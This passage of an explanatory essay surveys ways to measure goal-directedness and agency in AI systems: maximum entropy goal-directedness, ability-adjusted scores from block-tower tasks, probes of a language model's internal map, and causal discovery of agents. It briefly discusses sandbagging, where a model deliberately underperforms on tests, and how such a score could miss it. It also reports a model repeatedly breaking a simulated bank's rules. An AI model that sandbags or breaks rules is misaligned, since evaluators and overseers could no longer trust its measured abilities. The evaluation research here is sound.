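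$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\ln\hat\pi(D\mid s_D)-\ln\frac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here π is the system's real policy and Π_U is the set of model policies for the utility function *U*. The sum runs over the system's decisions *D*, each made in a situation *s_D* with |*D*| options.

The mouse in the example makes one move, and it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Each model policy is an imaginary mouse with its own rate of reaching the cheese, and we can score each policy by how well it predicts the real mouse's behaviour.

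| Success rate of the model mouse | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.15 |
| 99% | −0.24 |

The best model succeeds as often as the real mouse. It gives the real mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that never makes a mistake scores 0.69 nats. In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1, which equal the mutual information between the cheese's position and each mouse's move. MEG gives the perfect mouse the maximum score, although its effective empowerment was zero.

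### Finding the best model policy

Trying every success rate would be slow in a larger world. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the system can see the whole state at each step, every model policy has the same form:

$$\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_\beta(s,a')}}$$

*Q* is the value of an action, including what it makes possible later, with an adjustment that favours keeping later choices random. The only unknown left to find is β, which sets how strongly the policy favours valuable actions. The policy chooses at random when β is zero, is close to optimal when β is large and positive, and avoids the goal when β is negative.

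The algorithm picks a β, computes the policy, and compares the model's average utility with the real system's. If the real system's is higher, the algorithm raises β by some multiple of the difference. The 80% mouse has an average utility of 0.6 when cheese counts +1 and no cheese −1. If β starts at 0 and each step adds the whole difference, β rises to 0.60, 0.66, 0.68 and then 0.69, where the model mouse's average utility is also 0.6. The search can't get stuck on a false peak because there are none.

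When the goal is unknown, a second algorithm uses a neural network as the utility function and adjusts the network along with β. This search can miss the best fit, so its result is a lower bound on the true score. Both algorithms must try out policies in the environment, so a recording of the system alone isn't enough.

Averaging over recorded trials tends to overestimate MEG, because the formula uses the model policy that fits those trials best. MacDermott and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, which would be true if we chose the policy before seeing the trials. Suppose we watch a randomly moving mouse for two trials. Half the time it finds the cheese twice or misses it twice, and the estimate is 0.69. Otherwise the estimate is 0, so the average is 0.35, although the true score is zero. The error shrinks with more trials, but it is serious for anyone judging a system from a few runs.

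### What the score guarantees

Multiplying a utility function by two, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change what an agent should do, and it doesn't change MEG either. This is an advantage over fixing β at 1. If β were fixed, a mouse that always finds the cheese would seem easier to predict if cheese were worth 2 instead of 1, with an average log probability of −0.018 instead of −0.13.

MEG can't be negative. A system that chooses at random scores zero for every goal, and no system can score more than the sum of ln |*D*| over its decisions. Ten two-way choices therefore allow up to 6.9 nats. As with Orseau and colleagues' probability, a longer task can produce a higher score, so we should compare systems only on the same task.

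A system can reach the maximum score only by following a uniquely optimal policy or a uniquely worst one. If two of four exits are equally close to the cheese, a mouse that always takes the first scores 0.69 instead of 1.39, because the model policy splits its prediction between the two. That seems right, since the goal explains why the mouse avoided the far exits but not why it preferred one near exit to the other.

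MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal its decisions can't affect. If its decisions affect a goal only through an intermediate step, they prove that it scores at least as high for the step as for the goal. For example, if a commuter's decisions in the morning affect whether she reaches a meeting only through whether she catches a train, she scores at least as high for catching the train as for reaching the meeting. An evaluator who suspects a system of having a distant goal can therefore look for signs of it in the earlier steps. But it is hard to tell which goal is the system's ultimate one, because a step can score as high as the goal it serves.

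### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one extra square up. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff square and loses 1 for entering any other square.

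In the first experiment, agents followed the best policy but made a random move some fraction of the time. "Known goal" in the table is the score for CliffWorld's own points, and "unknown goal" is the best score the neural network found.

| Chance of a random move | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

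The scores fall as behaviour becomes more random, as they should, but the first drop is surprisingly large. In the other experiment, an agent that always followed the best policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8, so a 10% chance of a random move seems to remove over 90% of the score. This is probably because the model policies make minor mistakes more often than serious ones, while these agents were as likely to step towards the cliff as to waste a move. MEG therefore depends on which mistakes an agent makes, as well as how many. The unknown-goal score fell much less, perhaps because the network found a goal for which the cliff mattered less.

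The second experiment made the goal easier by stretching it over more squares, always with an agent that followed the best policy.

| Length of the goal | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When more policies succeed, success is weaker evidence of a goal, so the known-goal score falls, though it rises slightly at the end. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the real goal does. The best-scoring goal therefore isn't always the one used in training. With a one-square goal, the network's score is lower than the real goal's score, probably because the search missed the best answer.

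### Where the score goes wrong

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. Multiplying a utility function by a positive or negative number doesn't change its MEG score, so wanting cheese and hating it count as the same goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, making the score negative when a system does worse than random, but they leave it out to keep the definition simple.

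The symmetry is weaker with more options. On a multiple-choice question with four answers, always being right scores 1.39 and always being wrong scores 0.29, because there are three ways to be wrong. The lower score is still useful to an evaluator, because a model that gets every question wrong on a long exam probably knows the answers.

A second problem arises if the goal can refer to the system's own actions. A mouse that always turns left then gets the maximum score for the goal of turning left, and any other deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. They avoid the problem by defining goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, but someone has to choose those variables.

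An experimenter who tests for the wrong goal can miss the real one completely. Suppose a mouse always walks to the warmer end of a corridor, and the cheese is equally likely to be at either end whatever the temperature. The mouse scores 0.69 for warmth and 0 for cheese, so an experimenter who tested only for cheese would conclude that it wanders at random. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and say that a low score shows a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that there is none.

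Because MEG compares a goal's predictions with chance, it also gives a marble a score of 0.69 for reaching the lower end of a slope that tilts either way at random. A mechanical rule would predict the marble just as well, but MEG does not compare the goal with such a rule.

| System | Options we give it | MEG per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | None | 0 |
| Random walker | Left or right | 0 |
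| Thermostat | Heater on or off | 0.69 for keeping the room near 20°, even if wired backwards |
| Rock in the pipe | None, or stay and slip out | 0, or 0.69 for stopping the water |
| Cheese-seeking mouse | Left or right | 0.19 at 80% success, 0.69 at 100% |

The random walker's score of zero is the most secure result in the table because it holds for every goal. The stone and the rock score zero, as they did with empowerment, because we decided they had no choices. If we instead assume that the rock could have slipped out of the pipe, it scores as high as a perfect mouse.

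### No cheese and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) offer cases that they think break the definition. In the first, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. No strategy is better than any other, so all are optimal, and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence.

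The formula gives the opposite result, a score of zero. Without cheese, every policy earns the same utility, so there is only one level of success. The most random policy that attains it is choosing at random, so that is the only model policy. Subtracting the score of random guessing then leaves nothing, whether the mouse wanders, sits still or always turns left. MacDermott and colleagues use this argument to prove their theorem about goals that a system can't affect.

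Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are equal only in having no measured goal-directedness. The reply would matter if MEG divided each score by the highest one available, but it doesn't.

The case does raise a different difficulty. A hungry mouse might search every corner of the empty grid because it thinks there is cheese somewhere. It clearly wants cheese but still scores zero, because the formula uses the actual state of the world rather than the beliefs the mouse acts on. Putting cheese in the grid would reveal the goal.

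In the second case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the theorem may or may not apply, depending on how we model the situation. They have a point about its wording, which requires that no causal chain lead from the mouse's move to the utility. Here there may be one, since the mouse does move into the hole. But the proof only needs every policy to earn the same utility, so the score is again zero if utility depends only on ending up in the hole.

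The score would be above zero if we counted how long the mouse survived and it took longer to fall in going one way than the other. So the score depends on the model, but both results are sensible, because a mouse can't steer toward a hole it can't avoid, though it can steer toward falling in later. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which is a broader claim than these two cases support.

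They raise a stronger practical objection using an example with two mice. If each mouse chooses its move by guessing what the other will do, predicting one requires modelling what it believes about the other, including what it thinks the other believes about it. We could treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment and compute MEG as usual, but the score would then describe the first mouse's behaviour only against that opponent.

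### Performance compared with ability

Like the contest between agents and devices, MEG is hard to run on a language-model agent. It also gives a low score to a system that tries hard and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has for a goal it has been given, and score it as

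$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full ability}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

where *R* is the reward on a task. A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if that isn't very well, and 0 if it does no better than random.

The tasks involve blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. To find out how well a model *could* do, Everitt and colleagues measure its errors in a separate task where it estimates the height of a single block. They then simulate 10,000 attempts by a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks it believes are tallest.

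Two blocks picked at random from four have an average total height of 15 centimetres, and the tallest two average 17. Suppose a model could still average 16.8 despite its measuring errors, but its towers average 16.2. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

The second task gives the heights and asks for two towers that are as equal as possible, which tests whether the model will think through enough arrangements. The third task also makes the model build the towers, one move at a time. There is a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one it chose, and a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia interrupts the reply. The fourth task is the same as the third, except that the model must also measure the heights. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Much more capable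 models have since replaced all eight.

Most of the models fell short of their abilities on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, but went ahead without them and built the wrong towers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

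A long conversation can make a model worse at everything, so Everitt and colleagues checked whether that explained the gap. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they did the whole task on their own, so length wasn't the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, but it still performed well below what it could do.

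The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test of persistence, where a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, though they tested only eight models on one kind of puzzle.

A post about the work, *GDM paper*, objects that the test is mostly saturated, since Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score over 95% and even GPT-4 scores over 70%. Part of the reason may be that a careless model can score well on the tower task. By a rough calculation, measuring each of four blocks only once would still achieve about 85% of the gain from perfect knowledge. The post also points out that the method needs tasks that break cleanly into parts, which is true of few real jobs.

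The post suggests using the score to detect *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. That would work if the model held back only on the whole task. If it also held back on the subtasks, its measured ability would fall too, and the score could stay at 1. Everitt and colleagues say their approach assumes that small subtasks take less goal-directedness than large tasks, so a model that makes equally little effort on both will appear fully goal-directed.

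Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that adjusting for ability could in theory handle their stone and black hole examples, but the adjustment makes these cases harder to score. When no behaviour does better than random, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the adjusted score is undefined, while MEG still has a value.

### A similar comparison for newer models

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare performance with ability on a more realistic task, though they don't call the result goal-directedness. They used 1,451 records of 15 models serving customers of a simulated bank. An automated process graded how well each model handled seven parts of the work, such as planning, choosing actions and recovering from mistakes. Guo and colleagues then predicted each model's average grade from its scores on standard benchmarks, using a formula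 fitted to models from other companies.

| Model | Actual grade | Predicted grade | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.7 | 62.7 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 68.9 | 62.3 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.1 | 68.3 | −3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8 | 68.5 | −13.7 |

Each gap in the last column is the error of a prediction, not a measure of effort, and the predictions weren't very good. They missed by 4.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for predicting that every model would get the average grade of the others. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap is much larger than the average error. When Guo and colleagues restarted three models from the same points in earlier conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also more likely than GLM-5.2 or Claude Fable 5 to break the bank's rules repeatedly.

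That still doesn't show it wasn't trying. Everitt and colleagues measured the abilities their tasks needed, whereas general benchmarks may leave out a skill that matters in a bank. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Fable 5 by 77.1 to 63.5 on an instruction-following benchmark, but following instructions in a single reply may be easier than remembering a bank's policy through a long conversation.

### Looking for the goal inside a model

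A wrong move can also come from a wrong belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore combines tests of behaviour with readings of a model's internal activity. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI has released for anyone to run, moved towards a goal in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It received the whole grid as text.

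The model chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids but was right only 67% of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model's moves depended on the layout rather than on a bias such as favouring moves to the right.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Given two equally short paths, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model has learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The experiment revealed this attraction to keys,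 which was not part of the instructions, only because the researchers thought to put a key in the grid.

The researchers then trained *probes*, small networks meant to read information from a model's internal activity. A probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares from the activity just before the model began to reason. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers used these readings to reconstruct the map that the model seemed to be following, and checked its moves against that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

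The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the world and not from a lack of goal-directedness. The 58% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Some matches must be coincidence, since there are only four possible moves. Over all moves, the real grid also predicted the model's behaviour better than the reconstructed map did (about 87% against 82%). The map fitted better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that makes more moves count as correct.

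A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to move the agent or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from October 2026, gives more reason for caution. It covers 3,194 decisions by the same model on a single grid with a key and a door. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The model's written reasoning influenced its choices much more than the internal activity that the researchers edited. When they gave it part of the reasoning from another decision, it favoured the move that went with that reasoning, with a probability of 60% to 67%. Pushing its internal activity towards a chosen move worked in only 3.6% of cases,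 no more often than a push in a random direction.

Okcu and colleagues also came close to running MEG's unknown-goal algorithm on a language model. They looked for the values that best explained its moves, assuming that it favours valuable squares as the model policies do, but with β fixed at 1 and looking only one step ahead. On held-out situations, these values predicted 29% of the language model's moves when it had to answer without reasoning and 45% when it could reason first, compared with 25% for guessing.

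At points sampled throughout its reasoning, the move the model favoured was one of the best available 77% of the time. Simply assuming that its goal is to reach the goal square therefore seems to predict its behaviour much better than the fitted values do. As in CliffWorld, a low score for an unknown goal may only mean that the search didn't find the goal, so it doesn't show that the model hardly has one.

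## Finding agents by changing what their actions cause

A marble on a tilting slope gets the same MEG score as a mouse that always finds its cheese, because both reliably end up at the supposed goal. Kenton and colleagues look for a difference in how the two respond to change. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would charge a different price.

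### Variables and the rules behind them

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first directly changes the second. In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares on an icy floor, with cheese on the left or right. Its move *D* affects its new position *X*, which affects whether it gets the cheese, *U*, so the graph is *D* → *X* → *U*.

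Each variable also has a *mechanism variable*, the rule for how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism of *X* is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism of *U* is how often the cheese is on each side, and the mechanism of *D* is the mouse's policy.

An experimenter can intervene on either level. An *object-level intervention* sets a variable on one occasion, for example by picking up the mouse and putting it on the left-hand square. The mouse has already settled on its policy, so it can't adapt. Flint's displacements of a system on its way to a target are object-level interventions. A *mechanism intervention* changes the rule for all later trials, for example by putting the cheese on the left in most of them, so the mouse can learn of the change and adapt.

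### The mouse on the ice

As in the empowerment example, the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. A mouse that goes right can get the cheese by arriving as planned, or by slipping left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is there:

$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

Going left succeeds 30% of the time. In general, the advantage of going right is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which is 0.4 here.

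| Lasting change | Success going right | Success going left | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese on the right 10% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Ice reverses three moves in four | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Both of these changes | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese on the right 60% of the time | 55% | 45% | Right |

A mouse that switches to the left after the cheese moves, and back to the right when the ice changes as well, is adapting to what its moves achieve. In the last row, going right is still the better move, so a mouse that keeps going right might or might not be an agent. To find out, the experimenter needs a change that reverses which move is better.

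### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm finds the arrows by a method they call leave-one-out. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes the first and checks whether the second responds. The mechanisms count as variables too, so the mouse example has six variables. The algorithm finds *D* → *X* and *X* → *U*, and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. It also finds that the mouse's policy responds to both the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese. If no mechanism responded to any other, the algorithm would identify no agents.

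Next, the algorithm applies two checks to each arrow between mechanisms. The first tests whether the policy still responds to a change in a variable's mechanism when that variable no longer affects anything else. This separates what an agent wants from what is merely useful to it. If an experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so the arrow from the ice fails. The arrow from the cheese's location passes, because getting the cheese doesn't affect anything else in the graph.

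The second check is whether the policy stops responding when the action no longer has any effect. Suppose a hand carries the mouse to the right-hand square whichever way the mouse sets off. The mouse's choice then makes no difference, so it has no reason to choose differently when the cheese moves. If its policy does stop responding, the mouse was adapting for the sake of the result.

An arrow that passes both checks is *terminal*. The second algorithm labels a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Here the move is a decision, the cheese is a utility, and the position is neither. A third algorithm works backwards from a graph of agents to which arrows the experiments should find.

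The second check separates the marble from the mouse. The marble's response to the tilt doesn't depend on what rolling achieves. It changes direction when the slope tilts the other way, which looks like adaptation, but it still sets off towards the lower end even if a hand always carries it to the right-hand end. Some animals might fail for the same reason. A mouse that kept walking towards the smell of cheese after this had become pointless would count as no more of an agent than the marble.

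A simple system can pass both checks. One example is a toy mouse that repeats its last move if it got the cheese and switches sides if it didn't, so it needs to remember only that move and whether it got the cheese. On the ice, it goes right in 70% of trials, and in 30% after the cheese moves. If a hand always carries it to the right-hand square, it sets off in each direction half the time, wherever the cheese usually is.

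### Five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms together find the correct decisions, utilities and agents if five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's | The method merges agents that share a goal, or misses an agent |
| Agents respond to every change in the best possible way | An agent that learns slowly or doesn't notice the change looks like a rock |
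| Agents always break ties in the same way | An agent may switch when nothing is at stake, fail the second check and go undetected |
| Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects | A part that engineers redesign whenever its effects change looks like a decision |
| The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way | No available change may reverse the agent's best choice |

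Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive, and give two cases that break it. In one, a robot helps a person whose preferences it can't observe directly. Both want the person's preferences satisfied, so the method treats them as a single agent. In the other, an agent benefits only from how somebody else responds to its policy. A shopkeeper might be honest because customers choose shops with a reputation for honesty. Being honest with a customer who is already inside can't affect whether she came in, so no arrow leads from the honest act to the shopkeeper's profit, and the method would identify only the customer as an agent.

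The second assumption seems at least as restrictive for real systems, because animals, people and AI models rarely make the best response to everything. The toy mouse also violates this assumption, since it gets the cheese in 58% of trials when 70% is possible, but the method still identifies it correctly. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions for finding a decision. The graph must include something the agent cares about enough to adapt to, some available change must alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to that change. But under these conditions the method can also label things as decisions when they aren't.

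### Correcting a wrong model

The method can correct mistakes in the causal models that researchers use to judge whether an AI system is safe. Some learning programs have an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor uses these predictions to choose its actions, and the critic learns to make them accurate.

The actor and critic together choose actions for the reward they bring, but a standard analysis misses this if we model the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the machinery. That model seems reasonable, but in its graph neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's prediction to its goal of accuracy. This leads the analysis to the clearly wrong conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence either of them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used this case in 2019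 to question whether such analyses are reliable.

Suppose the critic predicts 5 points for one action and 3 for another, and an experimenter permanently cuts the first action's reward to 1 point. If we hold the predictions fixed, the actor keeps choosing the first action. If we let the critic learn, it lowers its prediction to 1, and the actor switches. The actor therefore adapts to the new reward only through the critic's predictions. Kenton and colleagues' method finds two agents with different goals here, so an analysis designed for a single agent doesn't apply.

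They also point out a gap in a 2021 argument by Everitt and four co-authors about recommendation systems. The 2021 paper proposed rewarding a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the system would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But if developers train the model on past clicks, its predictions depend on how users reacted to earlier recommendations. If recommendations started to change people's opinions in a different way, the predictions would change and the system would adapt. The system could therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. The graph in the 2021 paper didn't show this because it had no mechanism variables.

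### Rocks, thermostats and trained policies

| System | Lasting change | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Put a trampoline beneath it | Falls as before | Not an agent |
| Random walker | Put food at one end of the corridor | Keeps tossing its coin | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | Make the heater cool the room | Still switches it on when the room is cold | Not an agent without its designers |
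| Rock in the pipe | Widen the pipe | Stays the same size | Not an agent |
| Cheese-seeking mouse | Move the cheese or change the ice | Changes sides once it has learned | Agent |

The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have adapted to the altered heater. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to trained AI. A policy with fixed weights that has learned to go left will keep going left after the cheese moves, but retraining would produce a policy that goes right. The training process is therefore an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't.

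A trained policy that can *see* the cheese is harder to judge. It turns right when the cheese is on the right, but its rule is still to walk towards the cheese, so moving the cheese doesn't test whether the rule can change. Making the ice reverse most moves does test this, because a policy that can't learn will keep heading for the cheese and sliding away from it.

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. In the discussion of their post about the work, co-author Tom Everitt says that a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers and a spinal reflex from evolution. He suggests the term "proper agents" for systems, such as people, that can adapt without anyone redesigning them.

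Without that distinction, almost any manufactured object would belong to some agent. If bottles had wider necks, the makers of Filan's bottle cap would have made a wider cap. To judge whether a particular device is dangerous, we need to know whether the device itself can adapt. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes this ability a requirement for "functional agency", which excludes thermostats. It attributes some functional agency to a robot hand that changes its grip when one of its fingers stops responding well.

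### Fixed weights and adaptation in context

A language-model agent may be able to adapt during a task even though its weights are fixed. If a tool starts doing something different halfway through, the agent may detect the change from the results and use another tool.

The model's weights fix the rule that turns everything it has read into its next word, and nothing in the conversation can change that rule, so this isn't a change of policy if "policy" means the rule. But "policy" can also mean how the model tends to act at a given stage of its work, which can change as it reads.

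An appendix to *Discovering Agents* supports the second reading. It considers a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards. The program's code needn't change, but the result of one round affects its choice in the next. Kenton and colleagues treat the rounds as repetitions of one game. The program's policy then adapts to the rewards, so its choice counts as a decision. The toy mouse works in the same way. A language model that plays many rounds in one conversation also fits this description, with the transcript as its memory, so fixed weights don't by themselves prevent it from being an agent.

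In a 2023 follow-up post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, use Dennett's four levels of adaptation: evolution, experience, planning and learning from others. They put language models on the last and highest level, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt.

An evaluator could test an agent by giving it two tools, one that makes red labels and one that makes blue labels, and simulated customers who accept only red. After some rounds, the customers start accepting only blue. The agent passes the first part of the test if it switches tools. The evaluator then makes both tools produce a random colour and changes the customers' taste again. The agent now has no reason to switch, because its choice of tool no longer affects the colour. If it still switches whenever the customers ask for a different colour, it is responding to their words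 rather than to what its tools can do.

Psychologists already use a method close to the first part, called *reversal learning*. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a version for language models with up to 320 trials. The model answers "left" or "right" to each of four made-up words. All the correct answers swap without warning every 15 to 32 trials, which is long enough for a model to discover each change from its own wins and losses.

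Models don't always adapt to such changes. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model meant to behave like a human participant in psychology experiments. Centaur repeatedly chose between two options, and the better option changed at trial 50. On average, it shifted only weakly away from the old option, and on some runs it picked the same option throughout. The same weights would therefore count as an agent on some runs but not on others. However, Centaur's task is to imitate people, not to win rewards, so its failure may show only that it imitates them badly.

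*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) suggests that noticing the change is often the hard part. The agent had extra software that raised an alarm when recent observations contradicted its model of how things worked. Whenever the agent adapted to a new rule, the alarm had gone off first. After an alarm, it adapted in 90.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the set of experiments. In the four failures, it chose the wrong new rule or ran out of steps. The agent was tested with this software, so the results don't show that the underlying model would adapt without it.

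*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) finds that models can learn a new pattern from a conversation and still have trouble using it, though frontier reasoning models seem somewhat more adaptable.

An agent with fixed weights can also change its behaviour from one task to the next if it can store notes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents stored verdicts on their work and later corrections in an external memory. An agent based on Mistral Large succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a version that could look up documents but couldn't add to them. The memories also helped when researchers gave them to a different model. The adaptation can therefore be stored outside the model, where an evaluator who tested the model alone would miss it. But the experiment measured improvement from feedback, and didn't test whether the agents would respond to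 a change in what their actions caused.

### Objections and replies

MacDermott and colleagues object that the method requires labelling each variable by hand as a mechanism or an ordinary variable. Ryan Carey makes a more basic version of this objection in the discussion of the 2022 post. He argues that applying the method to a physical system requires knowing which part of the system is the policy, and which of the things that shape this policy represent the effects of its actions. He asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant fights because it represents a desire to save its queen. Carey doubts that such questions have right answers, and thinks the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it provides a way to identify them.

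Everitt agrees that the method depends on this division, but replies that repeating a situation gives a natural way to make it. Ordinary variables vary from round to round, while mechanisms stay fixed within a round but can change between rounds. This works well for a mouse that learns only between trials. Another reader of Kenton and colleagues' post points out that people can change their policy in response to a single event. An agent that rethinks its plan halfway through a task does the same, so an evaluator would have to decide where one round ends and the next begins.

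Another problem is the amount of work the procedure takes. Zachary Kenton, the paper's first author, estimated in the discussion that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but for each pair the published procedure may have to try every combination of settings of the other variables. This means up to 480 comparisons with six two-valued variables and almost 100 million with twenty, and each comparison needs enough trials for the system to adapt. The paper notes that more efficient methods exist, but they need further assumptions. Kenton also suggests combining variables into fewer, broader ones. He expects this would still show whether there is any agent, but not how many there are.

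MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG gives a graded score. The 2023 post proposes grading adaptation by how quickly a system adapts, how well it then performs, and which changes of environment and goal it can handle. It suggests measuring how well the system adapts by comparing its performance with and without the change.

Comparing success before and after the change can mislead if we use it alone. On the ice, a mouse that always goes right gets the cheese 70% of the time before the cheese moves and 30% afterwards. A mouse that moves at random gets it half the time both before and after, although it hasn't adapted. The toy mouse also maintains its success rate, at 58%, but only because it adapts. We would have to look at the change in behaviour as well as the change in success.

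Everitt also replies more broadly that these practical difficulties matter less than they seem to, because the work's main value is to make concepts clearer, and for that it is enough that the experiment could be run in principle. He says an algorithm for listing all the agents in an environment isn't possible, "at least not yet". This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but in making it he concedes that the algorithms aren't yet a practical test.

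### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a run of the complete algorithms on a physical system or a language model. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024), however, extends the theory to changes that only some of the agents know about before they choose their policies.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) comes closest to an experiment. It proves that any agent that responds well to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. The proof shows how to recover that model from the agent's choices.

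For example, suppose the mouse on a dry floor knows that the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, but we don't. We tell the mouse that we will put the cheese on the left in some fraction *m* of trials, and otherwise leave it where it would have been. The cheese is then on the right with probability 0.9(1 − *m*). As we raise *m*, an ideal mouse switches from right to left when this probability falls below one half, at *m* = 0.444. We can calculate the original probability from the switching point alone, as 0.5/(1 − 0.444) = 0.9.

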